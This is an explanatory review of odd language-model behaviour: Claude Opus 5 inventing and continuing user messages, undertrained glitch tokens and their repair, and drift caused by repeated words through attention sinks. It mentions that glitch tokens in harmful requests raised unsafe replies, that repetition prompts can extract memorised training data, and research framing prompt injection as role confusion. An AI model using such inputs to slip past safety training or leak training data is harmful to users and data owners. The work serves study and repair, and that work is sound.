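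The author takes the same result to rule out a fault in the chat template. It does rule out a fault that prints a fixed piece of the template in the reply, but the model would also be expected to continue the user's last word if the software had left out the marker that ends the user's turn. If that marker were always missing, the model should also have continued "The quick brown fo", which the author sent with no hyphens or other document format. Instead, Opus 5 answered in all 12 calls that the message seemed to have been cut off. The continuations also appeared on both Bedrock and Anthropic's API, which run the model on different serving software. A fault that affected only certain messages, on both services, remains possible but would be strange.

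### A return to the base model

The LessWrong poster came to think that Opus 5 was acting as a base model and simply continuing the text. Nicholls agrees in part. The idea explains the replies that begin mid-sentence, the variety of genres, the completion of "post", and why "see the story below" gives a story.

But a base model should write in the many styles of its training text, and these replies were narrower, often repeating the same subjects as well as Claude's favourite phrases. Of 160 early replies on Austin's Nerdy Things, 14 had "cartographer" or a related word in the first line. Some replies ended with a sentence disowning what came before, and Nicholls found that when the model wrote as Claude, it kept to some of Claude's limits. One LessWrong commenter disagreed about the style, finding the text "a lot more human" than Claude's usual prose. Another had seen some replies that were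 closer to a base model and others that were closer to the assistant. So the replies seem to come from a post-trained model that is continuing a document but still has habits from that training.

A chat model can write a user's messages even with its post-training intact. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu and colleagues gave chat models only the part of the chat template that opens a user's turn, and the models continued it with plausible user queries. The models had been trained on enough conversations to predict what tends to follow that marker. Xu and colleagues used the queries as training data for other models.

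*Magpie* removes much of the reason to suspect a leak, since a chat model in the user's position produces realistic requests from nonexistent users. It does not explain how Opus 5 got into that position. Xu and colleagues put their models there by controlling the template, but someone typing into claude.ai controls only the text of the message. The software normally adds the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

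### A turn that seems unfinished

Another explanation is that the markers were in place but the model gave them too little weight. After "see the below —", the wording strongly suggests that the user's text continues, while the markers show that it has ended. If the model gives more weight to the wording, it writes the rest of the user's message. If so, replies should continue from the user's exact last characters, and the model should later treat those replies as the user's text, both of which users observed.

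"The quick brown fo" counts against this explanation, because it is plainly unfinished and Opus 5 never continued it. Opus 5 did continue a block of page settings cut off mid-word ("title: The Carto"), so being unfinished isn't enough to get a message continued. The format also seems to matter, perhaps because people often make typing mistakes in chat messages but seldom send a bare settings block without wanting something done with it. This revised explanation fits the results, but the observers came up with it after seeing them. It fits "see the below —" less well, since that is an ordinary chat message until the dash.

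### Traces of safety training

One commenter on LessWrong noticed that the invented conversations often concerned mental illness, flattery, delusions about AI and attempts to break the model's rules. The commenter suspected that Opus 5 was drawing on examples from the safety stage of its post-training. If so, these themes should be common no matter how the message is worded or who sends it.

The reports don't show this. The LessWrong poster agreed that safety themes appeared more often than expected, but pointed out that people share shocking replies more readily than recipes. The commenter had also mostly used "see the transcript below", which may favour conversations with troubled users. The replies to bare punctuation on Austin's Nerdy Things were largely fiction and technical documents. Nicholls found that delusions involving AI were by far the most common theme, but Nicholls studies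 such delusions, and the saved memory was full of them.

Nicholls also suggests that training Claude to recognise users at risk has made these subjects prominent in the model. This is plausible and would be easy to test fairly, by sending one neutral message several hundred times from a new account with no memory and counting the themes in every reply. Even a clear excess of safety themes would only help to explain what the model writes once it starts inventing a message, not why it starts inventing one.

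### How models represent who is speaking

A commenter on LessWrong called the behaviour a problem of "role perception", meaning the way a model represents who wrote each part of its input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) studied this in other models using probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations how strongly it represents each token as user text, assistant text or tool output. The researchers placed assistant text between the markers for tool output. The "assistant" score should have fallen to zero if the models went by the markers, but it stayed between 85% and 98%. The probes likewise still identified user text as user text inside the tool markers, so writing style affected how the models represented roles more than the markers did.

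If Opus 5 works in the same way, it could represent a passage that reads like a user's message as the user's, even when the passage is in the assistant's own turn. This would partly explain why it later attributed the passage to the user. But the invented messages also contained Claude's typical phrases, which should have made that attribution less likely. The model may instead have inferred that the user must have pasted the text in, because nothing in the conversation asked for it.

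*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) covers 25 models and reports that some have an internal marker for their own messages, while twelve lack one. When the researchers copied the relevant activations into a user's message, the model claimed to have written it. The same change had no effect when they didn't ask the model who wrote the message. In models with a marker, the activations that determine whether a model claims a message as its own may therefore have little to do with how it continues a text. The two stages of Opus 5's behaviour, inventing a user's message and then disowning it, could have different causes.

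*Many Are My Names* (2026) also provides some evidence about the first stage. It applies sparse autoencoders to a model that is answering as an assistant, playing a role or telling a story. At an early layer, the ninth, the features mainly concern who is about to speak and what form of text the model is preparing. Steering with some of these features can replace a story that the user requested with comments from the assistant. If Opus 5 has similar features, Anthropic could check whether they differ between "see the below —" and "The quick brown fo", and whether steering with them restores the request for clarification. Nobody outside the company can run these tests, because it has not published the weights.

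### What could be foreseen

The ten replies to three hyphens differed because of random sampling, so even full access to the model would not reveal which attempt will go wrong. Someone inside Anthropic could read the probabilities of the first few tokens and estimate how often the model will start a document. An outsider can estimate the same rate by sending the message many times, which is where the 70% figure comes from.

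The subject of a reply was sometimes easier to foresee. Austin's Nerdy Things sent unfinished titles such as "The Cartographer of", formatted as headings, and used a list of words fixed in advance to count how often Opus 5 completed them with something absent or lost. It did so 10 times in 12 for the cartographer, 15 in 24 for an archivist and 13 in 24 for a librarian, but only 4 in 24 for a blacksmith and never in 24 for a cobbler, whose title it usually completed with the name of a place. Opus 5 chose absent or lost things more often for people who record or depict things than for people who make objects. It had predicted this pattern before the measurements, when it was shown some of its earlier replies. This is a real prediction because the rule is short and covers new cases, although it concerns only nine titles in one model.

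A small change to the same title produced refusals that nobody had predicted. When the author sent "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of", Anthropic's API returned a refusal with no visible text in all 12 calls. Without the number, it refused none of 12. It also refused none when a blacksmith replaced the cartographer, and one when "Survey" replaced "Maintenance". The author could not explain the result, and it does not follow from any of the proposed accounts of unfinished messages.

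## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model barely learned

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that can spoil the reply to an otherwise ordinary request, whereas the messages that confused Claude Opus 5 consisted of familiar words and punctuation. Finke (2025) gives an example in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", it wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model had evidently learned roughly what the token meant, but not how to write it.

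Glitch tokens became widely known in 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described a group of them in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI models. The most famous was "SolidGoldMagikarp". Simon Willison explained in a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, that another, "davidjl", was the name of a frequent poster on r/counting, a Reddit forum.

### How an entry goes untrained

Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model, and may use different text for each. According to Willison, OpenAI built an early tokeniser from text in which a few Reddit usernames were so common that the merges produced a token for each. If developers then leave Reddit out of the model's training text, those tokens stay in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in training.

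Training changes a token's embedding mainly when the token appears in the text. Each appearance adjusts the embedding slightly to make the words that followed more probable. A token that never appears keeps an embedding close to its random starting values. When someone types that token, the model's layers process those values the same way they process a trained embedding.

Byte-pair encoding also produces undertrained entries when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text, because the vocabulary keeps every intermediate piece used to build a longer token. If a text contains only "the" and "then", the merges may create "he" first and then "the". Every "he" is then part of a longer token, so the entry "he" never appears in the model's training data. Finke's list of troublesome tokens includes "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that often appears in capitals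 in software licences. GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY" as "Chanceability".

### How researchers find them

People can find glitch tokens by looking for unusual embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins found theirs among the tokens closest to the average of all embeddings. Another clue is the embedding vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. If a vector starts at length 15, loses 0.01% of its length at each step and gets no other adjustment, its length will be about 2 after 20,000 steps.

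Finke applied this reasoning to GPT-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. According to a passage quoted on frontpage, about 936 of the roughly 200,000 entries in its vocabulary have embeddings with a length of around 2. Finke inferred that these tokens probably never occurred in training. One reader objected that developers usually exempt embeddings from weight decay. Another suggested that the vectors had started near a common value and stayed there. If so, the tokens would still be untrained, but Finke's proposal to estimate the number of training steps from the vectors' length would not work.

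A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* objected more broadly that many influences affect an embedding's length. The argument also assumes that the model has separate vectors for reading tokens and for scoring possible next tokens. If it uses the same vectors for both, training lowers the scores of absent tokens at every step, which changes their vectors too.

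The clues in the embeddings also differ between models. In GPT-oss, many strange tokens have unusually long vectors and lie far from the average, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Researchers can therefore use embeddings to find candidates, but they need to check how the model behaves with each one. Tang and colleagues report that Sander Land and Max Bartolo (2024) used a repetition task for this check when they automated the search for under-trained tokens.

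GlitchProber (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses activations instead. Well-learned tokens are expected to keep most neurons within a usual range, so a token that pushes them outside it is suspect. GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches with gradients, which show how a chosen score would change if an embedding moved slightly in any direction. The gradients guide the search towards entries that are likely to make the model fail, so it can test those instead of the whole vocabulary. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

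Finke got round this requirement for GPT-5, whose weights are secret, by using the published embeddings of GPT-oss, which has the same tokeniser. Finke used them to identify suspect tokens and tried these on GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. Many did cause trouble, so the prediction succeeded on a closed model. It did not extend to other companies' models. Claude 4 always answered correctly about the same strings, and a reader on frontpage found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most of Finke's examples. Willison pointed out that Gemini has a different tokeniser, so a string that is one barely learned token for GPT-5 may be several familiar ones for Gemini.

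### Evidence about OpenAI's training data

Finke also used the strange tokens to investigate OpenAI's training data, which the company does not disclose. Many of the longest vectors for non-English tokens belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. (According to a later comment, Finke believed the lengths came from the 120b version of GPT-oss, the larger of the two.) The presence of these phrases in the vocabulary shows only that they were common in the text used to build the tokeniser.

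Finke tested whether the models had trained on the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors by asking three versions of GPT-5 and both versions of GPT-oss to translate each token and name its language. Each model had four attempts per token. A model receives each token as a single number, so it cannot work out the meaning from the separate characters. A correct translation therefore suggests that the token appeared in its training data. In the published table of 49 rows, the full GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 tokens and wrong all four times for 19. Finke concluded that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites.

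A correct translation is fairly good evidence that the phrase was in the training text, but a wrong one is much weaker evidence that it was absent, since the token may have appeared too few times for the model to learn it. The marking may also contain errors. A reader noticed that Finke had translated the Chinese for "uncensored" as "no code". Finke corrected this, but any marking based on the old translations could have counted right answers as wrong.

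Where OpenAI got the phrases is also unclear. The models tended to give more correct answers for tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (a rank correlation of 0.448). GitHub hosts lists of phrases for content filters to block, so the models could have learned the phrases without training on adult websites. Finke acknowledges that phrases common on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

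### Three tests for every entry

Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models. They asked each model to repeat the entry, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They counted an entry as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451, or 11.86%. The average over the ten models is 14.88%.

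These rates are far higher than the share of GPT-oss's vocabulary that Finke thought had never occurred in training, which was about 0.5%, but both the models and the definitions differ. An appendix to the paper gives the counts under narrower definitions, and the table shows them for five of the models as percentages of the vocabulary.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
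| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Across all ten models, 45% of the supposed glitch tokens passed the repetition test, and about 22% failed only the counting test. If only entries that the model cannot repeat count as glitch tokens, the average rate is about 8% instead of 15%.

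Counting letters is a doubtful test of whether a model has learned a token. The model receives each token as a number, so it can count the letters only if it has separately learned the token's spelling, and it could know the meaning without knowing the spelling. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the test, which suggests that the failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general inability to count.

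In the paper's own data, many of the counting failures seem to reflect the weakness of the smaller models rather than the rarity of the tokens in the training text. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, and so do the two Gemma models. The larger Llama has 14% fewer tokens that it fails to repeat than the smaller one, but 56% fewer that fail only the counting test. For Gemma, the figures are 7% and 51%. If rarity alone caused the counting failures, a larger model trained on similar text should share most of them, although a larger model may also learn more from a token's few appearances.

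Tokens labelled as glitch tokens do cause trouble in use. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 of them from each of five models and tested them in three practical tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying a sentence exactly, and completing code that used the string as a name. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. There is no matching figure for normal tokens, so some of these failures may have nothing to do with the token. Glitch tokens are much rarer in ordinary text than in the vocabulary. Only 1.9% of the questions in four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming contained one.

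### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

If a model has barely learned a token but has learned its parts well, it might do better when given the parts instead. This depends on the model being able to handle a split that its tokeniser would not normally make. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is one of the studies that found models can handle such splits. Another paper that Tang and colleagues cite (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) found, according to its title, that models handle them better in some languages than in others.

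Models also produce unusual splits in their own writing. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, had three models write text, then ran each text back through the model's own tokeniser. A model might have written "no" and "body" as separate tokens where its tokeniser would use the single token "nobody". At least one such mismatch appeared in 17.7% of the 100-token texts from Llama-2-7b and in 53.0% of the 400-token texts. The model continued writing from these unusual splits, since each token depends on the ones before it. But the mismatches affected fewer than 0.6% of tokens, and many of Llama-2-7b's involved special marker tokens, so the result is weak evidence about prompts with unusual splits throughout.

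The simplest repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token. When Tang and colleagues did this for every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B, they fixed 36.82% of them, or about 8,100. But 9.73% of the normal tokens, about 10,300, then failed at least one test, so the overall glitch rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B it rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

The damage occurs because the tokeniser builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In the earlier example, deleting the rule for "he" would also prevent it from forming "the" or "then". Qwen's tokeniser builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so "Infrastructure" failed after Tang and colleagues deleted the rule for "rastructure". Models' tolerance of unusual splits therefore has limits.

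Breaking the tokens into smaller pieces did not reliably help. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the rules for a glitch token's parts, and then for the parts of those parts. The share of glitch tokens fixed went from 36.82% to 33.14% and then 37.84% in Llama, and from 40.73% to 44.23% and then 38.61% in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew each time.

### Searching for a replacement

GlitchPatch, the method Tang and colleagues propose, edits the token sequence after the tokeniser has finished and leaves the merge rules unchanged. It replaces "rastructure" only when that string is itself a token in the finished sequence, using other tokens that spell the same letters. "Infrastructure" still reaches the model as one token.

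The program chooses these replacements in advance. For each glitch token, it looks for ways to split the text into tokens that passed all three tests. "fortawesome" might become "fort" and "awesome", or "for", "taw" and "esome". The program then tries the parts, and neighbouring pairs of parts, on some extra prompts and uses how often they fail to roughly estimate how well each candidate will work. It keeps up to eight candidates and discards any that fail a further check of repetition, spelling or counting.

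The program scores the remaining candidates on 12 new prompts, four for each skill. Some are harder than the original tests, such as spelling the string backwards. The score, called utility, is

U = N_fix / m − κ × N_reg / m₊ − λ × Δ / B

where m is the number of prompts (12) and m₊ is the number that the model passed with the original token. N_fix counts the prompts that it failed before and passes now, and N_reg counts those that it passed before and fails now. Δ is the number of extra tokens, and B is the most that the program allows (8). Tang and colleagues set κ, the penalty for new failures, to 2 and λ, the penalty for length, to 0.02.

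Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with "fortawesome" as one token. With "fort" and "awesome", it still passes those 4 and also passes 6 of the 8 it failed before. This split adds one token, so its utility is 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.4975. With "for", "taw" and "esome", the model passes all 8 but fails 1 of the 4 it passed before. This split adds two tokens, so its utility is 8/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8, or about 0.16. The program chooses "fort" and "awesome", even though the model passes 10 prompts with that split and 11 with the other.

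In this example, one new failure cancels out the gain from six repairs. The length penalty hardly matters. The large penalty for new failures rarely matters either, at least in Qwen3.8-27B, where changing κ from 1 to 2 raised the share of glitch tokens fixed only from 87.18% to 87.50%.

The winning candidate needs a utility above 0.05 and must pass four more prompts before the program adds it to its list of replacements. If the model fails all 12 scoring prompts with the original token, m₊ is zero and the formula cannot be calculated, so GlitchPatch does not replace the token. This rule excludes the tokens the model handles worst, but it applied to only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

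The search also indicates that the rough estimate, a short calculation about the parts, predicts a working split for most glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, the program fixed 71.83% of them when it considered only the candidate with the best estimate, and 87.50% when it tested eight. For many others, the program has to run the model on the whole replacement. Simpler rules worked less often. Replacing each glitch token with the two parts that last merged to form it, without changing other tokens, fixed between 38% and 44% of glitch tokens in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length.

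### Repairs from outside and inside the model

Across the ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced the average glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. Under a narrower definition, which counts only tokens the model fails to repeat, it still fixed 82.24%, so the choice of definition affects the repair rate much less than it affects the number of glitch tokens. GlitchPatch cannot repair single bytes or short pieces that have no other spelling, which made up 5% of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

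Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three repairs that work inside the model. GlitchProber is a form of steering that corrects activations during a run. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with the embeddings of up to ten nearby normal tokens. GlitchCleaner, by Fan, Li and Li (2026), adds small trained branches to selected layers. These branches become active when a target token appears.

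| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, of about 1.58 million | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | less than 0.1% |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it never changes their numbers. This is only a small advantage over the internal repairs, which broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000. Its advantage in glitch tokens fixed is much larger. GlitchPatch did best despite having the least access to the model. Its replacement tokens have embeddings that the model learned from plenty of text, while the internal methods have to construct a correction.

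The comparison probably favours GlitchPatch somewhat. Tang and colleagues configured the other methods themselves, and GlitchPatch chooses its replacements with prompts that test the same three skills as the final evaluation, though in different words. The practical tasks are a fairer test. GlitchPatch still did better on them, raising average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner.

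Replacing a glitch token with a better split also made the 32 tokens after it 3.8% more predictable to the models, measured by their average negative log probability. The effect on safety was larger. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had another model judge the replies. GlitchPatch reduced the share judged unsafe from 23.4% to 6.1%. The requests were worded the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the tokeniser split the text.

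The list of replacements works only for one version of a model. If the developers train the model further, they have to repeat the search, which took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Repeating it takes little compute, but a split found by testing one version can't safely be assumed to hold for the next.

### Whether the newest models have glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one source for each model. Finke's experiments support the claim for GPT-5.

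The source for Opus 5, the LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, uses "glitch" for a strange response to a whole message, "see the below —", whereas Tang and colleagues use it for a fault in one vocabulary entry. Rather than a rare token, the message contains three common English words and a dash, and nobody in the thread reports that Opus 5 fails to repeat or spell any of them. One commenter compares the message to a special character that once had a similar effect on ChatGPT, but this is a guess.

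The source cited for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, titled *ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop*. Repeating a token endlessly is a different fault from being unable to repeat it even once, and the title does not suggest that the token was rare.

GPT-6 or Opus 5 may well have glitch tokens, but neither source shows that either model does. The tests on Qwen3.8-27B and the two Gemma 4 models are better evidence that the problem persists, because these models are also from 2026 and each failed to repeat thousands of entries in its vocabulary.

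## One word repeated many times

Glitch tokens cause trouble because models have barely learned them, but some models also drift into unrelated text when a prompt contains, or asks for, a long run of one common word that they have learned well. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, give the example of the open model Pythia-12b, which began to describe 3D printing after receiving the word "as" 50 times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that such output could contain text the models had memorised in training.

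Yona and colleagues trace the drift to attention sinks. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of the model's attention whatever its content. Attention sinks also occur in ordinary text.

### Why models park attention on the first token

An attention head's weights must add up to one, so the head has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song et al., 2026) calls this "attention underload". During training, many heads come to put the surplus on the first token. If a head gives the first token a score of 4 and three other tokens a score of 0 each, the first token gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%, of the attention. The entries of the first token's value vector vary much less than those of other tokens' value vectors, so mixing it in has little effect on the residual stream.

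In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing. This prevents over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink also carries information about the whole input, so it may do more than absorb surplus attention.

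Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence marker before every text, and this marker normally becomes the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the marker or its position matters by swapping the marker with the 16th token. The paper's sink score is the share of all heads that give a position more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama-2-7b, the swap only lowered the first position's score from 0.93 to 0.92, and the marker scored 0.76 in its new position. In Mistral-7B, the first position's score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Both the marker and the position can therefore create a sink, but their importance differs between models.

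### How early layers mark the first token

Llama models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. They do not add a position number to a token's embedding, so they need another way to detect which token is first.

Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer in LLaMA-2 marks the first token. Heads in this layer tend to score other tokens higher than the token they are processing, so most tokens receive a mixture of other tokens' values. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, so its output consists entirely of its own value. After this layer, a single neuron can perfectly separate first tokens from later ones.

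In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to a few entries of the first token's residual stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) independently located the same step in the MLP of Llama 2 7B's second layer. The added numbers, called "massive activations", are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal activations. They stay in the stream through the middle layers, until a layer near the end adds similar numbers with the opposite sign.

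Large activations attract attention because the model rescales each vector to a standard length before the next attention step. For example, (1000, 2, −1) and (1000, −3, 4) both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0) when divided by their lengths. The first token's rescaled vector is therefore nearly the same whatever the word is, so attention heads in later layers can learn queries that match it. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that queries tend to point towards the keys of tokens with massive activations and away from the keys of other tokens.

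### Why a run of copies looks like a first token

Suppose the value vector of "hen" in the first attention layer is v = (2, 1). If "hen" is the only token, it gets all the attention and the output is (2, 1). If there are three copies and the head gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the output at the last copy is

0.2v + 0.3v + 0.5v = v = (2, 1)

The attention weights don't affect the attention output, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. RoPE can change the weights but not the values, so the position of each copy doesn't affect the output either.

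In practice, something usually comes before the run, such as an instruction or the beginning-of-sequence marker. Let one earlier token have the value u = (0, 3), and suppose the head favours tokens other than "hen", scoring this one 4 points higher than each copy of "hen". With n copies, the earlier token gets the weight w = e⁴/(e⁴ + n), and the output at the last copy is wu + (1 − w)v.

| Copies of "hen" | Weight on the earlier token | Output at the last copy |
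| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | (0.04, 2.96) |
| 10 | 0.85 | (0.31, 2.69) |
| 100 | 0.35 | (1.29, 1.71) |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | (1.90, 1.10) |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | (1.97, 1.03) |

The output approaches (2, 1), the result for a single "hen". Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed beginning followed by n copies of a token, the vector at the last copy approaches the vector that the token would have alone, and in a one-layer model the difference shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by n. The result also holds for models with many layers. The proof does not give the number of copies a particular model needs, so Yona and colleagues also measured the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 with up to 500 copies of each of four tokens after a short prefix, and the difference clearly shrank there too.

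Once the copies look like first tokens, they activate the sink neurons, acquire massive activations and draw attention in later layers. The proof also suggests a reason for the drift. If the last copy has nearly the same vector as the word on its own, the model should continue as if the text had just begun with that word, and the request to repeat it should lose its influence. This only partly explains the drift in chat models, because the chat template adds other tokens after the repeated words. Yona and colleagues do not explain how the disturbed attention leads to the particular text a model writes.

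### What the interventions showed

Yona and colleagues looked for sink neurons in four open models and recorded roughly how many copies of a token it took to create a sink.

| Model | Copies needed | Sink neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 |

When they set the output of these neurons to zero, the unusually large activations shrank in all four models, both at the beginning-of-sequence marker and along the run of repeated words. This is good evidence that the same few neurons produce the large activations in both places.

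The earlier step is less certain, because Yona and colleagues found the behaviour of the first attention layer described above only in LLaMA-2. The other models may mark their first tokens differently. Even in LLaMA-2, three of the six tokens they repeated ("Another", "bit" and "dust") did not create sinks. The proof covers every token, so longer runs of these three might have created sinks. Nobody has shown what distinguishes them from the tokens that worked, so even someone who knows the mechanism has to test each word.

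The account also led to the new prediction that some sequences of different tokens would activate the same neurons. Yona and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA-2.

### The fix and its cost

The fix is a very narrow form of steering that holds a sink neuron at a normal value. While the model reads the prompt, the fix records the neuron's value at the second token, where it should be low, and copies that value to every later position. It also uses that value for each token the model generates. The first token keeps its massive activation, so the ordinary sink remains.

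Yona and colleagues illustrate the improvement with output from before and after the patch, but they do not report how often the patch prevents drift. They measured its side effects on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. LLaMA-2's scores changed by −0.18 to +0.97 points. LLaMA-1's score fell 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and barely changed on the others. Mistral's scores fell by 0.48 to 1.11 points on all five.

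Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the Llama models, but Mistral did worse on all five tests, which suggests that the patch does slightly harm it. One possible reason is that some models also have massive activations at punctuation marks, which the patch would remove. The patch requires access to the model's internals. An operator without that access can block messages that contain long repetitions, but this leaves the mechanism in place.

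### Independent tests

Kiya and colleagues ran the closest independent test. They made the 16th token of ordinary sentences attend only to itself, as a first token must. If the explanation is right, this should create a sink in the middle of a sentence. The sink score at that position rose from 0.01 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7b, from 0 to 0.51 in Qwen2-7B and from 0 to 0.47 in Pythia-1b, but only from 0.04 to 0.15 in Mistral-7B. Making the change only in the first three layers produced at least 90% of that score in every model. Changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect, which fits the claim that models detect the first token by other means.

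They also tried runs of 64 identical tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When a different token interrupted the run at the second or third position, massive activations appeared only before it. No marker or instruction preceded these runs, so even the earliest copies were indistinguishable from a first token. This probably explains why 64 copies were enough here, while Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands.

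When the input was nothing but identical tokens, the sink score at the first position was zero in all five models that Kiya and colleagues tested. Fu and colleagues likewise found that Llama 2 loses its first-token sink on such input. These results are consistent with the explanation, because if all 64 tokens carry the mark, the sink spreads over the whole run and no single token can get 30% of the attention from most positions.

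The evidence is weakest for Pythia. In Pythia-1b, even an interrupted run produced almost no sink at the first position. The larger Pythia-12b, which drifted into writing about 3D printing after only 50 copies, may behave differently, but Yona and colleagues did not identify sink neurons in it. Some drift may therefore have another cause.

Researchers also disagree about how massive activations and sinks are related. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats sinks as a consequence of massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that changing where a model rescales its vectors can suppress the massive activations while preserving the sinks. They also found that training a model without either doesn't necessarily make it worse at predicting text. If so, the weakness comes from a common design choice that developers could avoid.

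GPT-oss, a newer design, has a learned number in the softmax denominator of each attention head, which absorbs surplus attention without needing a real token. GPT-2 adds position information directly to the embeddings, so it can distinguish identical words at different positions. Fu and colleagues found that both models keep their first-token sink on repeated input. They looked only at attention patterns, so their results don't show whether either model resists drifting into unrelated text.

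### Shorter runs and newer models

Yona et al. and Kiya et al. tested the mechanism only in open models from 2024 or earlier. Studies of other effects of repetition cover newer models but do not test this explanation.

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) tested 13 open models on much shorter runs. Each input repeated a noun up to 30 times, followed by a new sentence with a gap where a noun could go. Qwen2.5-14B gave the repeated noun an average probability of 0.22 in the gap after three copies, but 0.07 after 30. In the three models that Wang also tested with the gap directly after the run, the probability instead rose as the noun was repeated more, then levelled off.

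In 12 of the 13 models, the average probability peaked before 30 copies, so repeating a word more times for emphasis can make a model less likely to use it in the next sentence. Wang emphasises that the probability fell from its peak in all 13 models, but this measure is less informative because it cannot be negative, since the probability at 30 copies is one of the candidates for the peak. Wang does not claim that attention sinks are responsible.

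In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants, including some closed ones, to count the items in lists such as "a, a, a". Each model counted correctly up to some length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 that could be far from the true count. About 5% of all outputs contained no valid single number, and some of these were blank or repeated the prompt.

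Dai and Fan propose that models count with a limited supply of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers. They tested this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which made its first error at 27 items. Until then, activations along one direction in the residual stream tracked the count closely, but they stopped doing so when the answers became wrong. Replacing the activations across a list with those from a list of another length changed the model's answer. But for lists too long for the model to count, Dai and Fan could not reliably restore the correct count by fixing the activations along that direction at chosen values.

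## Gibberish prompts found by optimisation

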